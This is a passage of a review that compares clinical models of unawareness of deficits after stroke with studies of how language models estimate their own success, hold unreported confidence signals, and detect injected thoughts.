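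Two researchers traced each patient's lesion from a scan without knowing whether the patient was unaware. Software then used the lesion's position to estimate which long fibre tracts the stroke had probably cut. Pacella and colleagues compared the resulting maps between aware and unaware patients, adjusting for age, education, lesion size, time since the stroke, weakness, neglect and memory span.

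Unaware patients more often had damage to the insula, the temporal pole and the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps to control movement. They also more often had disconnections in four tracts, which Pacella and colleagues group into three systems:

- The premotor loop links the striatum with frontal areas that prepare movements. Pacella and colleagues think that damage to it makes it hard to monitor movements and learn from failed ones.
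- The limbic system includes connections between the hippocampus, the amygdala and the cingulate cortex. They suggest that its disconnection impairs general beliefs about oneself, the ability to foresee problems and the ability to consider other people's views.
- The ventral attention network links the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes with the lower frontal cortex. Its disconnection might stop signs of paralysis from standing out.

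Pacella and colleagues compared statistical models using Bayes factors, which express how many times better one model predicts the data than another. Adding any one of the four tracts to the patients' clinical and demographic details gave a Bayes factor of about 180 to 570. Adding a single damaged structure instead gave a factor of only 1.2 to 3.2. The best model included all the tracts and structures together.

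Other work supports the general picture. Monai, Bernocchi and colleagues (2020) used a similar method in *Multiple Network Disconnection in Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* and also described the condition as a disconnection of several networks. Klein, Ullsperger and Danielmeier (2013) found in *Error awareness and the insula* that the insula appears consistently in research on noticing errors, and linked it to anosognosia.

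The evidence for what each system does is much weaker. Pacella and colleagues classified patients only with the usual 0-to-3 interview scale, which does not distinguish a patient who misses a failed movement from one who notices it but keeps his old belief. They based the proposed functions on earlier research and did not test them in the 174 patients. Strokes also tend to damage neighbouring areas together, which makes it hard to separate the contribution of each tract. The disconnections themselves are estimates, inferred from the lesions rather than from scans of the tracts.

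### Do these systems match the models?

The three systems fit parts of the models fairly well if one accepts the functions that Pacella and colleagues propose.

| System | Cognitive Awareness Model | Dynamic model |
|---|---|---|
| Premotor loop | Comparator, for movement | Noticing errors, part of online awareness |
| Limbic system | Database and its updating | Metacognitive knowledge, but also anticipation |
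| Ventral attention network | Perhaps the system that brings a mismatch into awareness | No equivalent |

The match with the dynamic model fails for anticipation. Pacella and colleagues attribute to the limbic system both a patient's general beliefs about himself and his answer about whether he could reach a table with his left hand. Toglia and Kirk instead group anticipation with noticing errors. The pyramid model makes anticipation a separate level, but Pacella and colleagues propose no separate brain system for it.

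The clearest evidence linking the premotor cortex to online awareness comes from a single patient. After Gandola and colleagues stimulated his premotor cortex, his online awareness improved temporarily, but his knowledge of his deficit did not. Pacella and colleagues' method could test this link on a larger scale if researchers scored each patient's awareness of failed attempts separately from their general beliefs about the deficit. If the idea is right, damage to the premotor loop should predict worse scores on the attempts, and damage to the limbic system should predict worse scores on the beliefs.

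For cognitive deficits, Sigala and colleagues describe an account that gives the Cognitive Awareness Model a different anatomy, with the comparator in a system centred on the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. In this account, mismatches reach awareness in the medial prefrontal cortex, which must interact with memory structures in the temporal lobes to update the database. They add that intellectual awareness should depend mainly on memory, and emergent and anticipatory awareness on executive control. Patients with prefrontal damage should therefore fail to notice their lapses, while those with temporal damage should notice them but not learn from them.

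Fleming and colleagues' patients with temporal lobe damage provide a small part of this test. They did worse than healthy people on a delayed recall test, yet their confidence in their answers on the memory task was about as accurate as healthy people's. This fits the prediction that temporal damage spares noticing. But the prediction also requires that the patients' general opinion of their memory was out of date, and Fleming and colleagues examined only confidence in single answers. The patients' memory loss was also fairly mild, perhaps too mild to prevent them from updating that opinion.

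The model's anatomy fits the results from the error tasks less neatly. Maier and colleagues favour a theory in which people detect errors by comparing the response they made with the one their brain works out afterwards. This comparison needs no stored belief about ability, so a person could notice a wrong key press without having any opinion of their own attention. If the theory is right, the comparator in the Cognitive Awareness Model may have little to do with detecting errors. It would operate later, when people judge what their errors mean about themselves.

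### Which divisions have anatomical support

No double dissociation between lesions supports any of the divisions. The best supported division is between the early error signal and awareness of the error, because two research groups studied different patients and reached similar conclusions. Clinicians' models do not include this division because they cover only what patients notice, know or expect.

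| Division | Main anatomical evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Early error signal and awareness of the error | Two small lesion studies, in one direction | Patients with a normal signal who are unaware of their errors |
| Perception and memory | One lesion study in one direction, with support from imaging | Patients with the reverse pattern on the same two tasks |
| Predicting errors and recognising them afterwards | One group of five patients | Patients who predict well but do not recognise errors |
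| Knowledge and online awareness | One lesion study, in which frontal damage impaired both | A lesion that impairs either one alone |
| Explicit and implicit awareness | One sample, with doubtful measures | Measures that compare both kinds with actual performance |

The evidence that unawareness of paralysis involves several brain systems is stronger than any of these, but it concerns the condition as a whole and does not show that each system supports its own kind of awareness. It may also not apply to unawareness of memory or social difficulties. Terneusen and colleagues left out studies of physical deficits partly because earlier work had found that unawareness of those deficits was unrelated to unawareness of cognitive ones.

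## Language models' estimates of their own success before and during a task

The clinical models divide awareness by what a person knows and when they know it, so researchers can look for the same divisions in a system without a brain. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions and writes code. People call it an agent when software also lets it run commands, read the results and choose its next step.

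### What a deficit means for a language model

The word "deficit" implies a loss. The sales manager had a good memory before his crash, and his opinion of himself was correct then. A language model has no such earlier healthy state.

The nearest thing to an injury in a language model is probably quantisation, in which engineers store the model's numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) adapted the treatment in which patients watch videos of their own paralysis. The researchers showed quantised models text that the models had generated and asked about their state, but the models did not become consistently better at recognising it. However, the text offered few clues, whereas a patient who watches his arm lie still has clear evidence of paralysis.

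Most researchers use a simpler reading, in which a model's deficit is whatever it fails at and its lack of awareness is the gap between its own estimate of its success rate and the actual rate. Performance discrepancy methods make the same comparison in patients. The comparison is easier with a model because automatic tests can check whether its code works, so nobody has to rely on a relative's opinion. But this reading does not distinguish an ability that a model has lost from one it never had, and it counts failure at a task as a deficit even if most people would fail too.

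The three kinds of awareness in the pyramid model then correspond to three measurements.

| Kind of awareness | The sales manager | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual | Says that his memory is poor | Rates its general ability at a type of task |
| Anticipatory | Expects to forget items on today's trip | Estimates its chance of success before a particular task |
| Emergent | Notices in the shop that he has lost track | Lowers its estimate while an attempt is failing, or flags its own error |

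"Emergent awareness" has its clinical meaning here. In papers on AI, "emergent" usually describes an ability that a model develops without specific training for it.

The match is weakest for emergent awareness, because researchers usually prompt the model for an estimate at every step, and patients who need such a cue score lower on Bivona and colleagues' scale.

There is little evidence on the intellectual level of awareness in language models. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, gave four models descriptions of prediction problems, such as estimating an outcome from medical or survey data, and asked them to rate their own skill at each. These ratings were comparatively unreliable predictors of performance, and on many of the problems the models' confidence in individual answers was more informative. But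 the two measures differed in form as well as generality, because the skill ratings were verbal and the confidence came from the probabilities the models computed. All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Overconfidence and discrimination

Overconfidence is the mean predicted success minus the actual success rate. Discrimination is how well the predictions separate successes from failures. Researchers usually measure it by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect discrimination.

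Suppose a model attempts ten programming tasks and solves four. Beforehand, it gave these chances of success:

| Outcome | Estimates (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Solved | 95, 95, 90, 85 |
| Failed | 90, 80, 80, 75, 75, 65 |

The model's average estimate is 83 per cent and its success rate is 40 per cent, so it is overconfident by 43 points. But it discriminates very well between the tasks it solves and the tasks it fails. Of the 24 possible pairs of a solved task and a failed one, the solved task has the higher estimate in 22 and ties in one, so the AUROC is 22.5 ÷ 24, or 0.94.

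Subtracting 43 points from every estimate would remove the overconfidence without changing the order of the tasks or the AUROC. A second model that gave 40 per cent for every task would not be overconfident, but its AUROC would be 0.5, and no adjustment could make its estimates useful for choosing between tasks.

A patient's discrepancy score resembles overconfidence, since it compares two overall levels, whereas Fleming and colleagues measured discrimination in their patients with prefrontal damage.

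### Predictions before a task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama models on 1,140 short Python programming problems. They asked each model how likely it was to solve a problem in one attempt, and separately had it try the problem. They switched off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the problem before making its prediction.

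Every model overestimated its success rate, though most discriminated better than chance between problems they would solve and problems they would not. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. Barkan and colleagues did not test people on the same problems, so their results do not show whether programmers would judge themselves any better. They report that other researchers found that models usually discriminated about as well as people or better on trivia questions.

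In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) compared a large model, GLM-5.2, with two small ones, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer terminal, such as configuring a system or repairing software. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone, and the researchers calculated its actual success rate from repeated attempts. On TBLite, a set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points, in the same order.

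Adding each gap to the model's success rate on TBLite gives its approximate average estimate.

| Model | Actual success (per cent) | Overconfidence (points) | Average estimate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73 | 13 | 86 |
| Tmax-9B | 55 | 22 | 77 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42 | 38 | 80 |

The models' success rates differed by 31 points, but their estimates differed by only 9. Qwen3.5-9B had the largest gap between estimated and actual success mainly because it performed worst, not because its estimate was unusually high. Scores based on patients' predictions have the same weakness, since a large gap can mainly reflect poor performance.

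Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training on terminal tasks. The training raised its success rate by 13 points, but its average estimate of its own success did not rise and may have fallen slightly. In the petrified self, a patient's ability falls while their opinion of it stays the same. Tmax-9B's estimate also stayed roughly the same, but its ability rose, which made the model seem more self-aware.

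### Learning from failure

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models revise their estimates after failing by offering them sequences of nine contracts. Each contract was a programming problem that paid $1 for a correct solution and cost $1 for a wrong one. The model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined, with its earlier contracts and results still in the conversation. The researchers chose the problems so that each model could solve about half of them.

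The first model in the worked example would accept every task, because all ten of its estimates are above 50 per cent, and it would lose $2. If it subtracted 43 points from each estimate, it would accept only the two tasks it had estimated at 95 per cent and earn $2.

The real models behaved similarly. Their decisions were approximately rational given their estimates, but the estimates were too high. Experience helped some of them. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half the offers, the ideal rate, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 gained most, but even they still expected to succeed more than half the time.

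The improvement came mostly from accepting fewer contracts, as the models became only slightly better at telling which problems they could solve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stated estimates fell much less than its acceptance rate. Barkan and colleagues attribute this gap to risk aversion, since the model accepted contracts only when its estimated chance of success was well above 50%. In a patient, a similar gap between words and behaviour might suggest implicit awareness.

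The prompt told the models that a failed contract meant they had been overconfident, so a model that became more cautious may have been following an instruction, and one that did not change had ignored a strong hint. What the models learned also depended on results in the current conversation, and nothing carried over to the next sequence. According to the dynamic model, repeated surprises should change lasting beliefs about oneself, but this experiment could not have produced such a change. The models were more like Schacter's golfer, whose shock at his lapse did not last.

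### Noticing failure during a task

To study longer tasks, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 software repair tasks, with up to 70 actions for each. After every action, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. Most models' estimates did not improve as they worked through a task, although the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Models that reasoned at length before acting were no better than the others at estimating their own success.

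The Sonnet models' discrimination improved at first and later fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on tasks they went on to fail, until the early difference disappeared. Confidence that rises even as an attempt fails is the opposite of emergent awareness. But several of these models discriminated much better when asked to reflect on the finished work.

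Factual questions are a simpler test of whether a model notices its errors. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), the model Gemma 3 27B answered about 7,200 trivia questions, 75.5 per cent of them correctly. The researchers then showed it each of its answers and asked whether the answer was correct. Gemma rejected 32 per cent of its wrong answers and 2 per cent of its correct ones, so roughly five in six of the answers it rejected were wrong.

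When the researchers asked for a second answer, Gemma changed 97 per cent of the errors it had caught and 27 per cent of those it had missed. Only about a third of the changes to wrong answers produced a correct one, and overall accuracy rose from 75.5 to 79.2 per cent. Gemma was better at rejecting wrong answers that the researchers had supplied than at rejecting its own, especially when the supplied answers were implausible. That may be because its own errors are the wrong answers it finds most plausible. The model's internal activity was a better predictor of which errors it would catch than its stated confidence was, which suggests that its stated confidence leaves out some of the relevant information.

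Like Maier and colleagues' arrow task, this experiment prompted a judgement about every response, so it doesn't show whether Gemma would detect the same things unprompted halfway through a task.

### Newer and larger models

Measurements from the second half of 2026 suggest that models judge their own success well when they finish a task but poorly before that. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6. The models searched the web to answer difficult questions and stated their confidence at every step. At the last step, stated confidence separated correct from incorrect answers with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no measure averaged more than 0.60, and 90 per cent of the way through, none reached 0.70.

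The low figure halfway through doesn't have to mean that the models failed to notice something, because the outcome may still have been uncertain at that point. Li and colleagues found that the models often abandoned one line of search for another, on average 8.5 times per attempt on one set of questions. Low confidence is reasonable for an agent on a bad line of search, even if it will soon find a better one and answer correctly.

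Abandoning a line of search may be a sign of emergent awareness. Li and colleagues detected these switches from phrases such as "let me try a different approach", which suggest that the agent has recognised a problem and adjusted to it. Crosson and colleagues call this recognition compensation. However, an agent might use such a phrase out of habit, so researchers would need to check whether switches happen more often when the current search is going badly.

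The good result at the end may not hold for other kinds of work. In *From Sequence to Structure* (2026), stated confidence on a set of airline tasks had an AUROC of 0.485, slightly worse than guessing.

Neither Li and colleagues nor Suvarna and colleagues tested the strongest closed models of late 2026, which might judge their own success more or less accurately. Li and colleagues excluded closed models because some of their measures required the probabilities the model computed. Data are also lacking because, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), most benchmarks of ability record whether agents succeed but not whether they signal that failure is likely.

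### Do the measures come apart within one model?

Testing whether anticipating failure and noticing it are separate abilities requires measuring both in the same model on the same tasks. The best evidence comes from Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), who tested three models, then at or near the frontier, on 100 difficult software tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They collected estimates of success before each task, at three points during it and after it. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on 35 per cent of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 on 27 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro on 22 per cent.

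| Model and measure | Before | 25% done | 50% done | 75% done | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, overconfidence | 35 | 32 | 28 | 12 | 39 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, discrimination | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, overconfidence | 77 | 65 | 58 | 45 | 55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, discrimination | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, overconfidence | 37 | 31 | 10 | −10 | 34 |
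| Claude Opus 4.5, discrimination | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The clearest separation is between overconfidence and discrimination, the ability to tell attempts that will succeed from those that will fail. During the tasks, Claude's overconfidence fell from 31 points to −10, so it ended up slightly underconfident. But its estimates fell about as much on attempts that succeeded as on those that failed, and its discrimination dropped to near chance. Someone who looked only at overconfidence, as one might look only at a patient's discrepancy score, would mistake this general pessimism for better recognition of failure.

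Asking the models to look for bugs before judging the finished work had a similar effect on GPT-5.2-Codex. Its overconfidence fell from 39 to 26 points, but its estimates dropped almost equally on good and bad work. Gemini's and Claude's estimates dropped more on bad work, which would be an improvement in noticing errors, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Claude's estimates distinguished successes from failures better before the tasks than during most of them, while Gemini's showed the reverse. In patients, researchers would call this pattern a double dissociation between anticipation and noticing. Here the differences could easily be chance, because Gemini solved only 22 of the 100 tasks, and with so few successes the 95% confidence interval around an AUROC of 0.64 runs from about 0.50 to 0.78.

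The estimates also came from a separate copy of each model, which judged whether the copy doing the task would succeed or had succeeded. This judgement may differ from the working copy's own estimate, just as some of Marcel and colleagues' patients gave different answers about the examiner and about themselves.

Good discrimination during a task does not necessarily show emergent awareness. If an agent estimates a 90 per cent chance of success throughout every easy task and 30 per cent throughout every hard one, its estimates separate successes from failures at every step, although it never notices anything going wrong. To isolate emergent awareness, researchers have to compare successful and failed attempts at the same task, which requires several attempts at each task.

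Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, to state its chance of eventual success at each step of a simulated household task, rewarding estimates that were close to the outcome. The training greatly reduced the mismatch between stated confidence and actual success rates. The agent could then tell from its first step which tasks it would fail, but had more difficulty telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. Some signs of this second ability appeared early on in a different set of text-based games.

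Anticipation therefore seems to have improved more than noticing. This is better evidence than Kaddour and colleagues' table that the two can change separately, because Hathidara intervened and measured the effects. But Hathidara trained only one small model, once for each version of the reward. Failure on a particular attempt may also be harder to predict because it depends partly on chance, as in the web searches.

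### Is there an order among the three?

None of these studies tests whether one kind of awareness in a model requires another. The closest thing to a counterexample is a single terminal task that Suvarna and colleagues describe. Qwen3.5-9B estimated its chance of success at 18 per cent and solved the task in 1 of 32 attempts. When it then reviewed the attempts, it scored 31 of them as successes. It correctly expected to fail but did not recognise its failures, which the pyramid's order rules out. However, the review came after the attempts rather than during them, and one task could show this pattern by chance. With 32 attempts per task, researchers could count such cases across a whole benchmark.

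There is also reason to expect language models to depart from the order, because they may learn which tasks are hard from their training text without first detecting their own failures on those tasks.

A proper test would be easier to run on models than on patients. Researchers could ask a model to rate its ability at a type of task, predict its success on particular tasks of that type, and report any problems as it worked. If they did each in a fresh conversation, one answer could not influence the next, and the model would not get tired. They could then count the forbidden profiles.

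## Information about themselves that language models hold but do not report

Researchers mostly measure a model's self-knowledge by what it states, but the model may hold information that its answers don't reveal, as Gemma 3 seemed to about its errors. Researchers can record every number a model computes, a far more complete record than any brain scan provides, but they still have to decide whether what they find amounts to awareness.

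### What a linear probe measures

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train to predict a property from these numbers, such as whether the model's answer is right. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and classifies the answer by whether the total is positive or negative.

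Suppose a model had only two activations, *a* and *b*, and training the probe produced the formula 2*a* − *b* − 0.5. After one answer, *a* is 1.0 and *b* is 0.4, so the score is 1.1 and the probe classifies the answer as right. After another, *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.9, so the score is −0.8 and the probe classifies the answer as wrong. The formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−score) converts these scores into probabilities of 75 and 31 per cent that the answers are right.

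Researchers fit the probe's weights on labeled examples, then test it on new ones. They keep the probe simple because a more powerful classifier might compute the property itself instead of finding it in the activations. But even a simple probe that scores well shows only that the information can be extracted with the right weights, and the model may never use it.

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, compared probes with the stated confidence of a small model, Gemma 3 4B. The model answered 57 per cent of 1,000 trivia questions correctly but gave nearly the maximum confidence 98 per cent of the time, so its stated confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.55). Probes that Cacioli trained on 2,000 other questions reached AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.84, depending on the layer and token they read.

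The probes had an advantage because they learned from an answer key. Cacioli then gave the model similar help. The model answered each of the 2,000 questions ten times, and Cacioli trained it to state a confidence that matched how often it had been right. The preregistered plan used only questions whose most frequent answer was right. Discrimination fell to 0.51 because nearly all the training examples showed high confidence, which gave the model little chance to learn when to express doubt.

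When Cacioli put the harder questions back, discrimination on new trivia questions rose to 0.77. But the model now gave almost every answer a confidence of 5 or 95 per cent and answered fewer questions correctly. Cacioli treats this unplanned result as exploratory. It suggests that training can narrow the gap between what a probe finds and what a model states, though the model may have learned to recognise hard questions without learning to read its own activations.

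### Compressed models that cannot report their compression

Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely, produces a much larger gap. In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata made 8-bit and 4-bit versions of four open models, which have 8 to 32 billion weights normally stored in 16 bits each. They asked every version whether it had an anomaly, whether it was quantised and how many bits its weights used, varying the order of the answer options.

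The 8-bit versions answered much like the 16-bit ones. Some 4-bit versions reported quantisation more often, but the results varied widely with the compression method. Izawa and colleagues attribute the change to general deterioration. Seeing their own text did not help the models either.

Izawa and colleagues used probes to test whether the models failed because compression left no trace or because they could not detect the trace it left. They had the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions answer 3,000 questions, then fed the answers to the 16-bit model and trained a probe on its activations to identify which version had written each one. The probe was right just under 40 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

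The researchers then gave all three versions identical questions and trained probes on each version's activations. Before the first compressed layer, the probes performed at chance. Immediately after it, their accuracy was nearly 100 per cent, and it stayed above 80 per cent in the final layers. Compression therefore left a clear trace in the models' activations but almost none in their writing.

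Training raised the 16-bit model's accuracy at naming the version that wrote a single text only from 33 to about 38 per cent. The model could spot poor writing mainly when it had better writing to compare it with. Given texts from all three versions, it reached about 60 per cent and usually recognised the 4-bit version's text.

Training on the activations seemed much more successful. Izawa and colleagues added the same small set of adjustable weights to all three versions and trained it to answer the question about bits. Each version got the same questions, so the answer could come only from the activations. Accuracy passed 90 per cent within about 600 training steps and eventually reached 100 per cent, even on wordings left out of training.

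The ability disappeared when the compression method changed. With two other methods, every 8-bit version answered "16-bit". Accuracy also dropped sharply when the researchers kept the original method but changed the size of the groups in which it compresses weights. Training on two methods together did not solve the problem. The models had learned to match particular traces with particular answers. Training also made the compressed versions answer yes more often to the vaguer questions about anomalies and quantisation, but it had the same effect on the uncompressed ones.

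The question about bits is also an odd test of awareness of a deficit. A clinician asks a stroke patient whether he can lift his arm, and would not call him anosognosic for not knowing which artery is blocked. The number of bits describes the injury rather than the deficit, and some compressed models may have lost very little ability. A closer parallel would be to find tasks that compression has made a model worse at and test whether its estimates of its own success on them fall too. One method lowered Gemma 3 27B's scores on general tests by around 20 per cent, so compression does sometimes cause a real deficit.

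Izawa and colleagues also point out that a stroke damages a patient's working ability to monitor themselves, whereas language models probably never had a way of monitoring their own compression. They prevented the models from reasoning before answering, and suggest that allowing it might help.

### Where stated confidence comes from

To find out whether a model uses the information in its activations, researchers have to change the activations and observe the effect. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) did this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They wanted to know whether a model works out its confidence when asked for it or has already done so while answering.

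Their prompt contained a question and the model's answer, followed by a line break and then a request to rate its confidence. A model processes text in order, so at the line break it cannot yet know that the request is coming. Kumaran and colleagues changed the activations at that point in several ways:

- They added a pattern that distinguishes high-confidence answers from low-confidence ones, and the stated confidence rose or fell accordingly. Adding it one token later had no effect.
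- They overwrote the activations for the answer with averages, which reduced confidence to the lowest category. Restoring the original activations at the line break recovered part of it.
- They transplanted the line-break activations from a question the model was unsure of into one it was sure of. Its stated confidence fell, though the question and its answer had not changed.

The model therefore seems to compute its confidence as it answers, store it, and retrieve it when asked. The stored information predicted stated confidence better than the probabilities of the answer's words alone, so stated confidence reflected more than how fluently the model had produced the answer.

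A language model's confidence rating can have a real source inside the model without being a good estimate of whether its answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence. The models later saw their answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or withdraw it and say "I don't know."

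Kumaran used AUROC to measure how well a model's confidence ratings in words predicted whether it would stand by its answer and whether the answer was right. The ratings predicted the decision better than they predicted correctness in all eight combinations of four models and two sets of questions, by 0.05 to 0.26. The median advantage was 0.13, compared with 0.02 when using the probabilities the models computed. The pattern also appeared in four models that reason at length before answering.

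If a model withdraws every answer it has rated below some threshold, its ratings will predict its decisions very well even if they are only estimates of being right. To exclude this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the computed probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision but barely predicted whether the answer was right. In Gemma 4, adding a pattern specific to stated confidence to the activations also changed how often the model withdrew its answers.

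A patient who says he can climb the stairs may similarly mean that he intends to try. If a model's stated confidence is partly a readiness to stand by its work, an overconfident model may be misjudging its chances less badly than its numbers suggest. The numbers would still mislead anyone who relied on them. However, Kumaran studied ratings of finished answers, and forecasts made before a long task may work differently.

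### Whether this resembles implicit awareness

Fotopoulou and colleagues inferred implicit awareness from how patients responded to sentences about paralysis. A probe that detects compression does not rely on any response from the model. Using one is more like seeing a stroke on a scan, which does not suggest that the patient knows about the stroke in any sense. The table shows what would be needed in each case, with an invented example of implicit awareness in a model.

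| Evidence | Stroke patient | Compressed model |
|---|---|---|
| The injury leaves a trace | A scan shows the stroke | A probe identifies the compression |
| Behaviour allows for the deficit | He says he can walk but waits for the nurse | It states that nothing is wrong but uses a calculator more often |
| The person or model reports the deficit | He says that his leg is paralysed | It states that its arithmetic has become unreliable |

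*Anosognosia in LLMs* provides evidence for the first row only. Researchers could test the second by offering a calculator to the compressed and uncompressed versions of a model on two kinds of task, one that compression has made harder and one that it has not. If the compressed version used the calculator more on both, compression might just have increased its calculator use in general. If it used the calculator more mainly on the tasks that compression had made harder, and still reported no impairment, it would resemble the patient who waits for the nurse.

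Researchers would also need to show that the trace causes this behaviour. They could run the same problem through both versions and transplant activations from the compressed version into the other, as Kumaran and colleagues did to study confidence, then see whether the recipient used the calculator more often. Because a transplant might also make the model worse at arithmetic, they would need to compare it with random changes of the same size. They could also erase the pattern that the probe reads in the compressed version. If that version still used the calculator just as much, it was probably not relying on the pattern.

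Kumaran's results on confidence come closer to implicit awareness. The probabilities the models computed helped predict which answers they would withdraw, even after controlling for their stated confidence. The models may therefore have acted on some uncertainty that their stated confidence did not reflect. But the probabilities' contribution was usually small, with a median of 11 per cent of the variation explained by all the confidence measures together, and the evidence is only correlational. Withdrawing an answer by saying "I don't know" is also close to an explicit admission.

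### Detecting an injected thought

A model's report about its internal state is hard to check when nobody knows what that state is. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by creating the state. The work first appeared in October 2025, when Anthropic summarised it for general readers in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025).

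Lindsey obtained a pattern for a concept such as "ocean" by recording a model's activations when someone asked about the ocean and subtracting its average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly.

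Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer along with Opus 4, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time with the most effective settings. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injections did not make it answer yes to unrelated questions more often, so it was not just becoming more agreeable. The ability depended heavily on a cue. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed one.

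Some failures look like implicit awareness but may show only that an injected thought affected the model's words. After an injection of "ocean", the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." This seems more like a man dropping a tray because his left hand is paralysed, which shows that he is paralysed but not that he knows it. Gripping the tray in the middle would suggest that he may know.

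In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an irrelevant word, "bread", into a model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, it accepted the word as its own. The model apparently consulted its earlier activity to decide what it had intended, much as people seem to check a movement against their brain's command for it.

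Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The model's description of its internal state must be accurate and must depend on that state, and the model must not have inferred the description from its own output. The model must also represent the state as its own, and not merely become more likely to say a word such as "ocean". Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments provide only indirect evidence for this last condition.

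#### What the model detects

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the models may be detecting only that something is odd. In Lindsey's test, every trial with an injection was also unusual, so a model could succeed without detecting anything about its activations in particular. Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept.

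Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false alarms and some correct detections. But they also often classified the obsession prompt as an injection. When Singh and colleagues offered a third option, that someone had manipulated the text, neither model could reliably distinguish injection from text manipulation. Llama mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly chose no manipulation. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models Lindsey used, which may be better at telling them apart.

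Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could detect that something had happened even when they could not reliably name the concept. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

Singh and colleagues argue that even a perfect detection score is not enough, and that researchers also need evidence of a separate process inside the model that monitors its other processes. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever its activity passed a threshold could detect injections reliably without representing anything about itself. Singh and colleagues also require that the model's report depend on information that is not available in the input. In several earlier experiments by other researchers, a simple probe that saw only the input did as well as the models.

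Clinicians are less strict, and count a patient as aware of his paralysis even if he learned of it from his doctors or by watching his arm. They count him as partly aware if he feels that something is wrong with his left side but cannot say what. By the same standard, a model that correctly inferred its error rate from its past answers would have intellectual awareness. The dispute over introspection therefore does not settle whether the clinical terms apply to models, because that depends on how accurate their self-assessments are and not on how they arrive at them. The dispute matters more for implicit awareness, because researchers who attribute it claim that something inside the person or model amounts to knowledge.

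### Denial without a motive

When people describe a model that wrongly answers "no" as being in denial, they may mean only that its answer was negative. Clinicians, however, use "denial" for a defence against distress, and none of these experiments provides evidence that a model is distressed or trying to avoid distress. Unlike patients, models may deny things because companies train them in how to talk about themselves.

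Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied this training in open models. Before Gemma 3 27B had learned to act as an assistant, it reported an injected thought about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. Another model, whose training stages are public, gained the ability to tell the difference when its developers trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Macar and colleagues traced the ability to groups of internal features, some of which respond to an injection and suppress others that would otherwise make the model answer "no".

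Yet training also seems to weaken the ability to detect injections. Developers train assistants to refuse harmful requests, and Macar and colleagues suspected that this teaches them to deny having thoughts. When they removed the pattern of activations associated with refusal from Gemma, its detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and its false alarm rate rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent.

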